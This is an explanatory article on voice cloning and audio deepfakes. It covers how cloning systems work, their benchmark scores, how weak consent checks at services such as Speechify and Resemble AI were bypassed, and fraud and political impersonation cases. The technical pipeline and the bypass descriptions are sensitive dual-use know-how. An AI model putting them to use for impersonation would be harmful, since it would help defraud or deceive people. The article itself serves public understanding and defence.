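# Voice cloning and audio deepfakes: impersonation, misinformation, and why detecting a fake voice is kept apart from checking a claim

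## Four questions to ask of a recording

Voice cloning uses software to produce speech that sounds like a particular real person. From a short recording of that person, often a few seconds long, a modern system can turn any text into speech that closely resembles their voice. People who have lost their speech to illness use it to talk in something like their old voice, and it also has uses in dubbing and audiobooks. Fraudsters and propagandists use the same software to fake recordings of people saying things they never said.

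Suppose that one weekday morning a short clip starts going round a city's messaging groups. A voice very like the mayor's says that the Alder Bridge is closed. There is no video, and nobody knows who posted it first. Most people who hear the clip will want to know whether it is real, and "real" could mean any of four things:

1. Is the speech synthetic, or has someone altered the recording?
2. Whose voice does it match?
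3. Did that person say these words, or approve them?
4. Are the words true?

Each question calls for different evidence. An audio analyst can look for traces of synthesis or editing, which is an origin check. Comparing the clip with recordings known to be of the mayor is a speaker check. Whether the mayor said it is an attribution claim, and the obvious first step is to call the mayor's office. Somebody can check the content claim (what the words assert about the world) by going to the bridge. A driver standing at the barrier knows that the content claim is true, but not whether the mayor made it.

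### How the answers come apart

Synthetic speech need not involve deception. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, thinks the term "voice cloning" probably began with researchers making synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, which can take away speech. When someone with the disease types a sentence and a clone of their former voice speaks it, an origin check should return "synthetic", even though the words are their own. Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, had the same use in mind, as well as carrying a speaker's voice over into another language. Other legitimate uses include a cloned dub that the actor has agreed to and an audiobook that the author lets a clone narrate. A detector that flags all of these recordings is working correctly,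 even though there is nothing wrong with them.

A matching voice does not show that a human being was speaking, because a clone is made to match the voice. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), Malinka, Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology gave a practising forensic voice examiner twenty Czech recordings, each with a separate genuine recording of the same speaker for comparison. The examiner's software calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one person spoke in both recordings than if two different people did. The four genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Four others were wholly synthetic clones from the commercial service ElevenLabs, and two of those scored 32.7 and 14.9, within the genuine range. The examiner knew that some of the recordings were fakes but did not raise the possibility of synthesis in the conclusions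 on those two. The study used only one examiner and four voices, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in casework.

A likeness also doesn't settle whether the person said the words. On 3 December 2026, an X account devoted to local crime posted a 23-second clip in which a voice like that of the Los Angeles mayor, Karen Bass, makes harmful remarks about immigrants. The local news report *Bass Blasts `AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026) covers the episode. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) quotes her response the next day: "The audio clip circulating online is fake. It is AI-generated." An analyst could test the claim that software produced the speech. Bass is the best-placed witness to whether the words are hers, but she also has the most at stake. Newsroom America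 reports her denial and no test of the audio. Evidence that the speech was synthetic would strongly support her but not quite settle the matter, because people sometimes approve words that software then speaks for them. Even if the speech turned out to be human, an impressionist could have recorded it.

Some recordings are authentic but make false claims. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026), a position paper on fact-checking spoken media, uses the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* as its example. According to the paper, Rogan suggested in April 2021 that young, healthy people might not need a Covid vaccination, was arguing against vaccinating children by November, and in December, with two guests, claimed that the vaccines were ineffective or harmful. Nobody disputes that Rogan said these things. Every episode would pass an origin check and a speaker check,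 even though the claims about vaccines are false.

A recording can also be fake while its claim is true. For example, a prankster might clone the mayor's voice to announce that the Alder Bridge is closed, unaware that engineers shut it an hour earlier. The mayor had nothing to do with the clip, but drivers who believe it are right to take another route.

Chun and colleagues check only whether spoken claims are true, and treat the detection of cloned voices as a separate problem of "media integrity and speaker authenticity". In their view, a cloned clip that states a fact should still get the verdict "True", while a different tool flags the audio as synthetic. The prankster's clip would therefore be rated true and flagged as synthetic. The two findings are clearly distinct, though it is debatable whether giving both serves the public well.

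The paper does not define "media integrity" or "speaker authenticity". Media integrity is most naturally read as the question of origin, since the paper elsewhere explains it as whether a signal or voice is synthetic or cloned. Speaker authenticity then has to cover both whose voice the recording matches and whether that person said or approved the words. These two questions can have different answers. The prankster's clip may well match the mayor's voice, but the mayor neither said nor approved any of the words.

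### Clones, deepfakes and edits

Text-to-speech software turns written text into speech. Voice conversion turns a recording of one person talking into the same utterance in another person's voice. Someone forging the bridge clip could type the sentence or speak it into a microphone, and the results might sound much the same. King also describes speech editing, which changes some of the words in an existing recording, usually through a transcript.

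A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person, whatever technique produced it. Usage varies. *Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abbas, Al-Obaidi and Al-Sultan, 2026) lists cloning alongside text-to-speech and voice conversion, as if it were another technique, while King uses the term only for building a text-to-speech voice from a small sample of someone's speech. Using "clone" for the product, rather than for any technique that makes it, avoids this confusion.

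An audio deepfake is speech that machine learning has generated or altered and that people are likely to mistake for a real recording. It doesn't have to imitate a real person. Jia and colleagues found that their system could produce voices belonging to no speaker in its training data, and an invented "eyewitness" describing cracks in the Alder Bridge would be a deepfake but not a clone. King defines the word by intent, applying it when a bad actor tries to pass off generated speech as natural. A definition by effect is easier to apply, because listeners can't hear intent and the same file can be an honest demonstration on one website and a hoax on another.

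Bona fide speech is speech that comes from a human speaker. The term describes how the sound was made, not whether the speaker is acting in good faith. A con man lying in his own voice produces bona fide speech, and so does an impressionist imitating the mayor.

A recording can also mix real and synthetic speech. Suppose the mayor did record a road announcement, but about another bridge, and a forger replaced that bridge's name with a synthetic "Alder". This is a partial spoof, a genuine recording with one stretch replaced by synthetic speech. Almost all of the clip is authentic, including the background noise and the mayor's breathing. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) defines the term more broadly, as any utterance that mixes bona fide and spoofed segments. *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* (2022)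 adds the reverse case, in which an attacker with only a little genuine audio inserts pieces of it into a synthetic utterance.

A recording can be faked without synthetic speech. Anyone with basic audio software can cut the "not" out of "the bridge is not closed", splice in a name from another speech, or slow a recording down until a sober speaker sounds drunk. A tool that looks only for synthetic speech will miss these edits, so the question about origin has to cover alteration as well. An even simpler method is to repost last winter's closure announcement as if it were today's. The audio is unaltered and the mayor did say it, but the implied date is false.

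### Misinformation, disinformation and impersonation

Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. Impersonation is the use of a false identity, so even a true statement in a stolen voice counts. The same clip announcing an invented bridge closure is disinformation when the forger spreads it, but only misinformation when a neighbour forwards it to be helpful.

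In every version of the bridge clip below, the voice sounds like the mayor's.

| What happened | Synthetic or altered? | Mayor's words? | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor recorded it and the bridge is closed | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary announcement |
| The mayor recorded it but mixed up two bridges | No | Yes | No | Misinformation |
| The mayor recorded it, knowing the bridge was open | No | Yes | No | Disinformation |
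| A clone read out a text the mayor had approved; the bridge is closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Announcement by synthetic voice |
| A prankster used a clone; the bridge happens to be closed | Yes | No | Yes | Impersonation |
| A forger used a clone to divert traffic from an open bridge | Yes | No | No | Impersonation and disinformation |
| An impressionist did the voice to fool drivers; the bridge is open | No | No | No | Impersonation and disinformation |

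The row with the impressionist shows why detecting AI is not enough. A perfect detector of synthetic speech would not flag that clip or the mayor's own lie.

### From a day of recordings to a few seconds

Convincing synthetic speech is older than cloning. King dates the first systems good enough for mainstream commercial use to the late 1990s. They stitched together snippets from tens of hours of one speaker's recordings, so they could only sound like that speaker.

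The modern history usually starts with WaveNet, a neural network from Google DeepMind that generated the sound wave directly, one sample at a time, with at least 16,000 samples in each second of audio. In *WaveNet*, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016) used 24.6 hours of speech from one professional speaker for the English text-to-speech voice. Listeners rated its naturalness at 4.21 out of 5, against 3.86 for the better of two older systems and 4.55 for real recordings. In another experiment, a single WaveNet could switch among 109 voices, but all were from its training data.

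Within two years, systems could copy a new speaker's voice from a small sample. Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018), at the Chinese company Baidu, did it with a handful of recordings in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples*. Jia and colleagues needed about five seconds of speech from a person absent from the training data, but the likeness was only fair. In one of their tests, raters scored the similarity between a clone and its target at 3.28 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for two real recordings of the same person. The group presented this gap as partly reassuring, reporting that the cloned voices could "easily be distinguished from real voices".

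Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, described VALL-E, a Microsoft system that cloned an unfamiliar voice from three seconds of audio. They trained it on 60,000 hours of English, which they estimated was hundreds of times more than existing systems used, and found that it could reproduce the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room. On one of two test sets, raters judged its speech slightly more natural than the real recordings. *VALL-E 2* (2024) described the system's successor as having reached "human parity".

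King points out that listeners' scores depend heavily on what else is in the test, so scores from different studies can't be compared. When synthetic speech outscores natural speech, King says, the most likely explanation is a badly designed experiment. King still accepts that synthetic speech is now natural enough that it may deceive listeners, and calls this a step change after decades of gradual improvement.

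More recent releases have made voice cloning cheaper and more accessible. In January 2026 the Qwen Team released models that clone a voice from three seconds of speech and cover ten languages, under a licence that lets anyone download and use them (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, 2026). In November the San Francisco company Zyphra released a compact model meant for everyday devices, along with its training code. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. To fake the bridge announcement, a forger now needs little more than a phone and a short recording of the mayor, who often speaks in public.

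## How a voice is cloned

To make the mayor's voice announce that the Alder Bridge is closed, a forger gives the software a recording of the mayor and the sentence to speak. The software combines the voice from the recording with the words of the sentence to produce speech that nobody has recorded. Most current systems do this in stages. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built by Alibaba, from beginning to end.

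### From a sample to a sound wave

The system can use the recording in two ways. One is to have a network trained to tell speakers apart convert it into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice but not the words. Two recordings of the mayor should give similar lists. The other is to use the recording as an audio prompt. The system continues from the mayor's real speech into the new sentence in the same voice, much as a language model continues a paragraph. This usually requires a transcript of the recording.

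A prompt holds more than an embedding does, including the speaker's pace and the echo of the room. In *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), continuing from a prompt gave a slightly better likeness than using an embedding on the same English test (0.715 against 0.700, with a maximum of 1), but slightly more wrong words (1.68% against 1.49%). The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in English between continuing from the sample and using it only as a reference for the voice. Doing both at once gave its best likeness.

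The next stage predicts the speech, usually as tokens. A neural codec is a compression program that cuts audio into short frames and replaces each frame with one or more tokens, which are entry numbers in a fixed codebook of sounds. The codec's decoder can turn the numbers back into audio. Once speech is a string of numbers, a model can learn to predict the next one, just as a language model predicts the next piece of text. What it learns is a conditional probability:

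$$p_\theta(a_1, \dots, a_T \mid x, s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, x, s)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the text to speak and $s$ is what the system has taken from the voice sample, either an embedding or a prompt. Each $a_t$ is the speech token at step $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the utterance, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The left side is the probability of the whole utterance given the text and the voice, and the right side is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

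Training adjusts $\theta$ until the tokens of real recordings become probable. To produce speech, the system picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and picks the next. Because the picks are random, the same sentence can come out a little differently each time.

Xiang and colleagues credit VALL-E, a 2023 Microsoft system, with establishing this approach. VALL-E's codec produced 75 frames a second, each with eight tokens. The first token gave a rough version of the sound, and the other seven refined it. One model predicted the first token of every frame in sequence, as in the formula, and a second model filled in the rest. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS uses 12.5 tokens per second of speech, so a ten-second announcement takes 125 sequential steps instead of VALL-E's 750, which shortens the wait.

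Packing more sound into each token can make a cloned voice less like the original speaker's. When Xiang and colleagues halved an earlier system's rate of 25 tokens a second but kept its codebook of 6,561 entries, the English likeness score dropped from 0.736 to 0.616. With a codebook nine times as large, the score rose to 0.775.

Even so, the tokens are only a sketch of the sound. Another model fills in the detail by producing a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. It uses a method called flow matching, which starts from random noise and changes it step by step into a plausible spectrogram:

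$$y_{r+\Delta r} = y_r + v_\theta(y_r, r)\,\Delta r$$

Here $y_r$ is the unfinished spectrogram, $r$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished), and $\Delta r$ is the step size. The network uses the token model's output, the sample's spectrogram and the speaker embedding to calculate $v_\theta$, the direction and speed of change. Developers can save time by taking fewer steps. According to the *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026), a four-step version of that system made almost no extra word errors, and its likeness score fell by about 0.01.

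Finally, a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave that a loudspeaker can play.

Some systems combine or skip stages. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes Maya1, a language model that predicts seven codec tokens for each frame: one for rhythm, two for articulation and four for fine detail. The codec's decoder then turns the tokens into sound without a spectrogram in between. The paper also describes MeloTTS, which goes from text to sound wave in a single network.

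### Typing the words or speaking them

A text-to-speech system generates the delivery itself. For "the Alder Bridge is closed", it uses the text and the voice sample to predict where to pause and which word to stress. Voice conversion instead takes the delivery, including the timing, from the forger's own speech. In the formula, $x$ then stands for the content of that speech, which an encoder has separated as far as possible from the sound of the forger's voice. The forger's hesitations carry over, and often the accent does too, so the result depends partly on how well the forger can act.

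Voice conversion suits a live phone call because the forger can simply talk. The software has to receive a short chunk of speech before it can send out the converted version, so the delay is at least the length of the chunk plus the processing time. Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the latest models let scammers respond to their victims while software repeats their words in someone else's voice. Researchers at the security firm NCC Group examined such tools in September 2025 and found them "accessible to those with even limited technical and financial means", as quoted in a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

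Text-to-speech can also be fast enough for live conversation, provided that a person or a chatbot supplies the text. Singh and colleagues describe Dia2, which starts producing speech after receiving the first few words of a sentence. They also cite a flow-matching system with a real-time factor of 0.030, meaning it needs about 0.3 seconds of computing to produce ten seconds of speech. That figure measures overall speed, whereas the person on the other end of the line would notice the delay before the first sound.

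### A few seconds or several minutes of speech

The text-to-speech systems described so far copy a voice from an uploaded sample, without having been trained on that voice. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning. The older alternative is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on recordings of one person. In the notation above, zero-shot cloning changes only $s$, while fine-tuning changes $\theta$.

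*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists what several popular tools need to clone one voice. GPT-SoVITS, which is free to download, needs between thirty seconds and two minutes of speech and about ten minutes of training. RVC, a free voice-conversion tool, needs 10 to 30 minutes of speech and about two hours of training. Among commercial services, ElevenLabs needs 2 to 30 minutes of speech and costs about $0.73, while Aliyun needs 20 to 30 minutes and costs about $645. Half an hour of speech is easy to find for a mayor with years of council meetings online. Zero-shot cloning matters more when the only recording of the target is a voicemail greeting or a short video.

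It is less clear how much the extra speech improves the result. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned their system on four speakers and measured word error rates of 1.51% to 1.79% in English. The same system had an error rate of 1.54% on the same sentences when given only short prompts, so fine-tuning did not make the words clearer. Fine-tuning is usually done to get a closer likeness, but Xiang and colleagues report no likeness scores for the four voices.

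### What the scores measure

Most published results rest on automatic scores, because listening tests are slow and expensive. To measure word error rate, a speech recogniser transcribes the synthetic speech and a program compares the transcript with the intended text:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words and $N$ the number of words in the text. The score does not indicate whose voice it is, and it includes the recogniser's own mistakes. Genuine recordings score 2.14% on a widely used English test. Several synthetic voices score lower, which shows only that the recogniser can transcribe them accurately. Xiang and colleagues found that pushing harder for a low error rate made the speech less natural and less expressive.

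Speaker similarity, the likeness score in the comparisons above, is the cosine of the angle between two speaker embeddings:

$$\text{SIM} = \frac{e \cdot e'}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert e' \rVert}$$

The embedding of the sample is $e$ and that of the clone is $e'$. The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The score depends heavily on the network that made the embeddings, so 0.76 does not mean that the voices are 76% alike. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), one system's clones scored 0.944, 0.866 and 0.766 with three different networks. The score also does not cover the mayor's favourite phrases, whose absence a colleague might notice at once.

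Developers often measure naturalness with a program that predicts the rating listeners would give. *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) uses UTMOS, while Xiang and colleagues use DNSMOS, which concentrates on audio quality. A clean recording of the wrong person could score well on either. Some teams also ask people, though often not many. For *SemaVoice* (2026), 12 raters scored 20 utterances for naturalness and likeness on five-point scales. These ratings don't show whether a listener who wasn't expecting a fake would notice one.

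Improving a voice cloning system on one measure can make it worse on another. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* reports that two rival systems, Qwen3-TTS and IndexTTS2, achieved very low error rates by giving every speaker a clean, studio-like voice that sounded less like the real one. The paper's own system kept the acoustic quirks of the sample but occasionally added words that were not in the text. If a fake clip is supposed to come from the mayor's phone, studio sound might be more likely to expose it than a few extra words.

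### The systems of 2025 and 2026

Many developers use the Seed-TTS-Eval test set. Its English part contains 1,088 items from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech. For each item, the system gets a sample of about three seconds. The table gives Xiang and colleagues' results, with likeness scores from two embedding networks, WavLM and ERes2Net. The top row compares each sample with another genuine recording of the same person.

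| English speech | Word errors | Likeness (WavLM) | Likeness (ERes2Net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 2.14% | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| F5-TTS (2024) | 1.83% | 0.647 | 0.742 |
| Seed-TTS (2024) | 2.25% | 0.762 | not given |
| MiniMax-Speech (2025) | 1.90% | 0.738 | not given |
| VoxCPM2 (2026) | 1.84% | 0.753 | 0.725 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT (2026) | 1.50% | 0.786 | 0.771 |
| dots.tts (2026) | 1.30% | 0.771 | 0.792 |
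| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS (2026) | 1.54% | 0.762 | 0.815 |

Several clones score as more similar to the sample than the speaker's own second recording does. A person's recordings vary with mood and distance from the microphone, while a clone takes everything from a single sample. Some developers also train their models to raise this score. In the last stage of training, Xiang and colleagues rewarded their model for likeness, as measured by a speaker-recognition network, along with intelligibility and predicted audio quality. The scores are good evidence that voice-comparison software will accept many clones, but weaker evidence that the speaker's family would.

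Small differences in the table mean little. VoxCPM2 scores higher than genuine recordings on WavLM but lower on ERes2Net. F5-TTS scores 0.647 in this table, 0.664 in *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* and 0.670 in *FireRedTTS3* (2026), all on the same English test. That spread is about as wide as the gap between first and third place in the WavLM column. The lead also changes quickly. The developers of dots.tts reported the best average likeness and error rate in June 2026, and the FireRedTTS3 developers reported better averages on both in August.

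Xiang and colleagues also tested two commercial services, ElevenLabs v3 and MiniMax-Speech-2.8-HD, on a harder set of English items. ElevenLabs made the fewest word errors, at 5.84%, compared with 6.71% for their own system and 7.37% for MiniMax. But its likeness score was only 0.489, compared with 0.766 for their system and 0.721 for MiniMax. The comparison is limited because a competitor ran it and ElevenLabs sells more than one kind of cloning. A low average likeness score also doesn't make the service harmless, as the Czech forensic examiner's results showed.

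Poor recording quality no longer does much to prevent cloning. Xiang and colleagues trained their system on deliberately degraded samples that imitated phone and Bluetooth microphones, echoing rooms and a hand over the microphone. Given real telephone-like samples, the system still reached a likeness score of 0.765, although the score is less reliable without a clean recording for comparison.

The system generates speech in 16 languages and can make a cloned voice speak a different language from the original speaker's, such as Korean for an English speaker. Across 12 such language pairs, its error rate averaged 4.05%, compared with 10.09% for its predecessor. Error rates are hard to compare between languages. In French, the system and its three closest competitors all had error rates between 8.7% and 9.8%, which suggests that the recogniser or the test sentences cause some of the errors.

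Emotional speech used to be a weakness of synthetic voices. Users of Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS can now describe the emotion they want in ordinary language or insert tags for laughter, sighs and coughs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used to rate the results, found that the system followed 80% of such instructions in English, though its ratings matched people's only 70% of the time on the simpler instructions. Likeness was 0.667 in this test, compared with 0.815 for ordinary English sentences. Part of that gap may come from the different test items and from the way real voices change with emotion, but a panicked clone is probably still harder to get right than a calm one.

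The broadest comparison of naturalness is a public leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, where people hear two voices without knowing their source and choose the better one. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS ranked first on 16 July 2026, in a statistical tie with Simba 3.2. The leaderboard uses the companies' own stock voices, so it doesn't measure how well the systems clone a voice.

### Checks on consent

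Commercial services can ask whether the person in the sample has agreed to the cloning. For the March 2025 report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, researchers at the American non-profit Consumer Reports used publicly available audio to try to clone a colleague's voice on six services: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify.

Brookman, the organisation's director of technology policy, told the senators that four of the six services, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, required only a ticked box or a similar declaration that the user had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but according to NBC Miami the researchers got past this by playing audio from a computer. That bypass explains why Consumer Reports counts four failures while Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* refers to five services with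 safeguards that are easy to bypass. Descript required a specific spoken statement of consent, which a forger could fake only by first cloning the voice elsewhere. Its identity check was weaker, since, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, it let people sign up with only a name and an email address.

ElevenLabs now has stricter written rules. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' policies, says that the service requires verification for its Professional Voice Cloning tool, blocks clones of celebrities and can trace any clip to the user who made it. In April 2026 Hassan asked ElevenLabs for its success rate in stopping people from cloning the public figures on its "no-go" list, and whether users must record the voice live. She also sent letters to Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED.

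In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, announced a complaint against Speechify to the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general. According to its *Draft Complaint* (2026), the consumer product Speechify Studio had begun asking users to read a script aloud as a check, but it accepted a recording of completely different words. Users could also skip the script by uploading a file, which is how the group's testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech. These are allegations, though the tests would be simple to repeat.

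Two months later the company tightened the rules for outside developers who build on its software. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains the new procedure. The developer requests a phrase, the speaker reads it aloud, and Speechify checks that the words are right and that the voice matches the sample. Each phrase works only once and soon expires, so an old recording of the speaker won't work. Developers have been unable to skip this step since 23 September 2026, although clones made earlier still work. The notice does not mention Speechify Studio.

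The new procedure combines a transcript with a speaker check, but the notice lists no origin check. A forger could therefore clone the mayor's voice with an open model and use it to say the phrase. Most forgers would not need to, since they can already use the open model to produce the bridge announcement without anyone's consent.

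## How cloned voices are used to deceive

The bridge clip is only one way to misuse the mayor's voice. A fraudster could phone the city treasurer in that voice and ask for an urgent payment to the contractor repairing the Alder Bridge. Cloning could also help a guilty mayor. If a journalist published a genuine recording of the mayor taking a bribe from the contractor, the mayor could say the voice was a clone, and some voters would believe it.

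| | Private message | Public clip | Dismissing a real recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who deceives | Fraudsters, possibly spies | Political opponents or pranksters, often unidentified | Usually the person on the recording |
| Whose voice | A relative, a boss or an official | A public figure | The person's own, with no clone involved |
| Who hears it | One person or a few | Anyone | Anyone |
| Channel | Phone call, voicemail or voice message | Social media and messaging groups | A statement about a recording already in circulation |
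| False belief | "This is someone I know or must obey" | "She said that" | "He never said that" |
| What follows | Lost money, data or accounts | A damaged reputation, perhaps lost votes | The speaker escapes blame |

A forger who sends a private message or posts a public clip wants people to accept a false claim about who spoke, while someone who dismisses a real recording wants them to reject a true one. Some cases fit more than one category. The 2024 robocall that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote came by phone, like a scam, but imitated a public figure's voice for a political purpose.

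### Calls and messages from a familiar voice

In October 2026 a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail that seemed to come from Steve Moser of the county sheriff's office. In this common type of scam, a supposed officer tells people that they have missed jury duty or face arrest. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) calls Moser the sheriff, but the local news story behind the article calls him a captain and quotes Chris Blackmon as the sheriff. "They cloned his voice," Blackmon said, adding that the scammers had also used Moser's picture. A resident who looked Moser up would have found a real officer whose face matched the picture and whose voice perhaps matched the voicemail.

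The sheriff's office is in a good position to know that Moser didn't make the call. Its claim about cloning is less certain, because Cole mentions no test of the voicemail and a person might have imitated the voice. Scammers also posed as police in Georgia and Pennsylvania that month. According to Cole, the reports from those states don't explicitly mention cloning, although some of the callers sounded like local officers.

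A longer-running campaign has impersonated senior American officials. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impersonators had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April, often to other current or former officials. By December it had traced the activity back to at least 2023. According to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the impersonators posed as White House and Cabinet officials, members of Congress and senior state officials. Their targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances. The alert does not name the officials who were impersonated.

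The first contact is usually a text message, and the sender almost immediately asks to move to an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. There the impersonator chats about a subject the target knows well, or offers a meeting with the president or a possible seat on a company's board. The impersonator can ask for a copy of a passport, a transfer to a foreign bank or an introduction to a colleague. Some ask for an authentication code that lets them copy the target's contact list, which gives them new targets and new people to impersonate.

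A cloned voice message suits this method because the forger never has to answer questions in the cloned voice. The forger can also prepare the message in advance and throw away bad attempts. But the alerts don't give the number of victims or separate the voice messages from the texts, so it isn't clear how much the voices helped.

Live calls are harder to fake, but people do fake them. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes one in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*. An attorney working with Farid on a sensitive case got a call from someone who sounded like Farid. The caller had also faked Farid's phone number and knew about the case. The attorney eventually became suspicious and called Farid back.

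The largest loss Cole mentions followed a call in February 2026 in which scammers used the cloned voice of a law firm's managing partner. A private bank transferred $108 million.

Three weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the FBI warned that fraudsters could pose as candidates to collect donations, sell goods that never arrive or steal personal data. According to the warning, as reported by Markovic (2026) in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, AI helps them make convincing voices, images and messages. One scheme promises donors a guaranteed return if their candidate wins. Another tells people that they aren't registered to vote and sends them to a fake registration page. Both would work without a cloned voice. The article describes no specific case of a candidate's voice being cloned, although its headline presents this as already happening,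 so it is better evidence of what the FBI expects than of what scammers have done with clones.

### What the loss figures cover

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. For 2025, it published a separate count of complaints involving AI for the first time. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion people reported losing to all online crime. The count covers every use of AI, including chatbots that write emails and software that makes fake photographs, and the report has no total for cloned voices.

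| Type of complaint | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | How a cloned voice could be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | A celebrity or executive recommends a fake investment |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | A "boss" asks for a transfer |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | A "relative" calls in distress |
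| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | An "official" demands money |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | An impostor attends a job interview |

Victims said they lost about $5 million to "distress" scams, which the report describes as calls in which a cloned voice imitates a loved one in trouble. This is the closest thing to a figure for losses to voice cloning, but it may include calls that used no clone, because a stranger sobbing on a bad line can be mistaken for a grandchild.

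The AI figures could be too low, since victims may not realise that software produced what they heard, and many never report the crime. The FBI sees the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion in the investment row as a sign that many victims don't know how far AI was involved, but part of that gap must come from scams that used no AI. Some victims may also wrongly blame AI. In government impersonation, the crime closest to the Florida voicemail, complaints involving AI account for less than 1% of the losses. Most people who pose as officials apparently still do it without any AI that their victims notice.

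A few large thefts could substantially change the total losses. The $108 million bank transfer is more than three times the 2025 losses from business email compromise involving AI, although it happened in a different year.

### Words attributed to public figures

A public clip can succeed without persuading anyone to pay, as long as people believe that a public figure said something or share the clip in case they did. *Bass Blasts `AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* describes a clip in which Mayor Karen Bass's voice says that Los Angeles "can afford to lose a few gardeners and cooks" because other migrants will replace them. The report gives no maker for the clip and no place or date for the remarks. John Alle, founder of a group called the Santa Monica Coalition, shared the clip and said that multiple AI sources had verified it. The report doesn't name those sources or describe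 their results, so the public had no more evidence for Alle's claim than for the mayor's denial.

At 9.40 on the morning after the clip appeared, the conservative site RedState published *Karen Bass Silent As Alleged Audio on Replacing Gardeners* (Weiss, 2026), whose headline treated her silence as news. Bass issued a denial later that day. Her team also warned residents about a fake clip on social media, without describing it or saying where it came from. This avoided spreading the clip further but left readers unsure which recording the warning was about. The mayoral election had taken place a month earlier, so the likely harm was to Bass's reputation and to the immigrants the clip insulted.

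In October the campaign of Nithya Raman, Bass's opponent in that election, filed ethics complaints against a super PAC, a political group that can raise unlimited money, over an AI-generated voice impersonating her (Seedorff, 2026, *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints*). Her campaign had an organisation to hold responsible, but nobody had identified who made the clip Bass denied.

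A recording can damage a politician without containing the politician's voice. On 11 October 2026 an X user posted a 47-second phone call about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas who had been out of public view for nine days with what his campaign said was flu. In the recording, a man asks about Talarico, and a woman who says she works at an Ohio mental health centre replies that he has just left its care. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026) reports that the centre said it had never treated Talarico, and that he said he had never been to Ohio. The woman could have been a synthetic voice, an actor or an employee who misread a screen. In all three cases, the centre's statement contradicts the claim that it treated him, and people can use that statement without analysing the audio.

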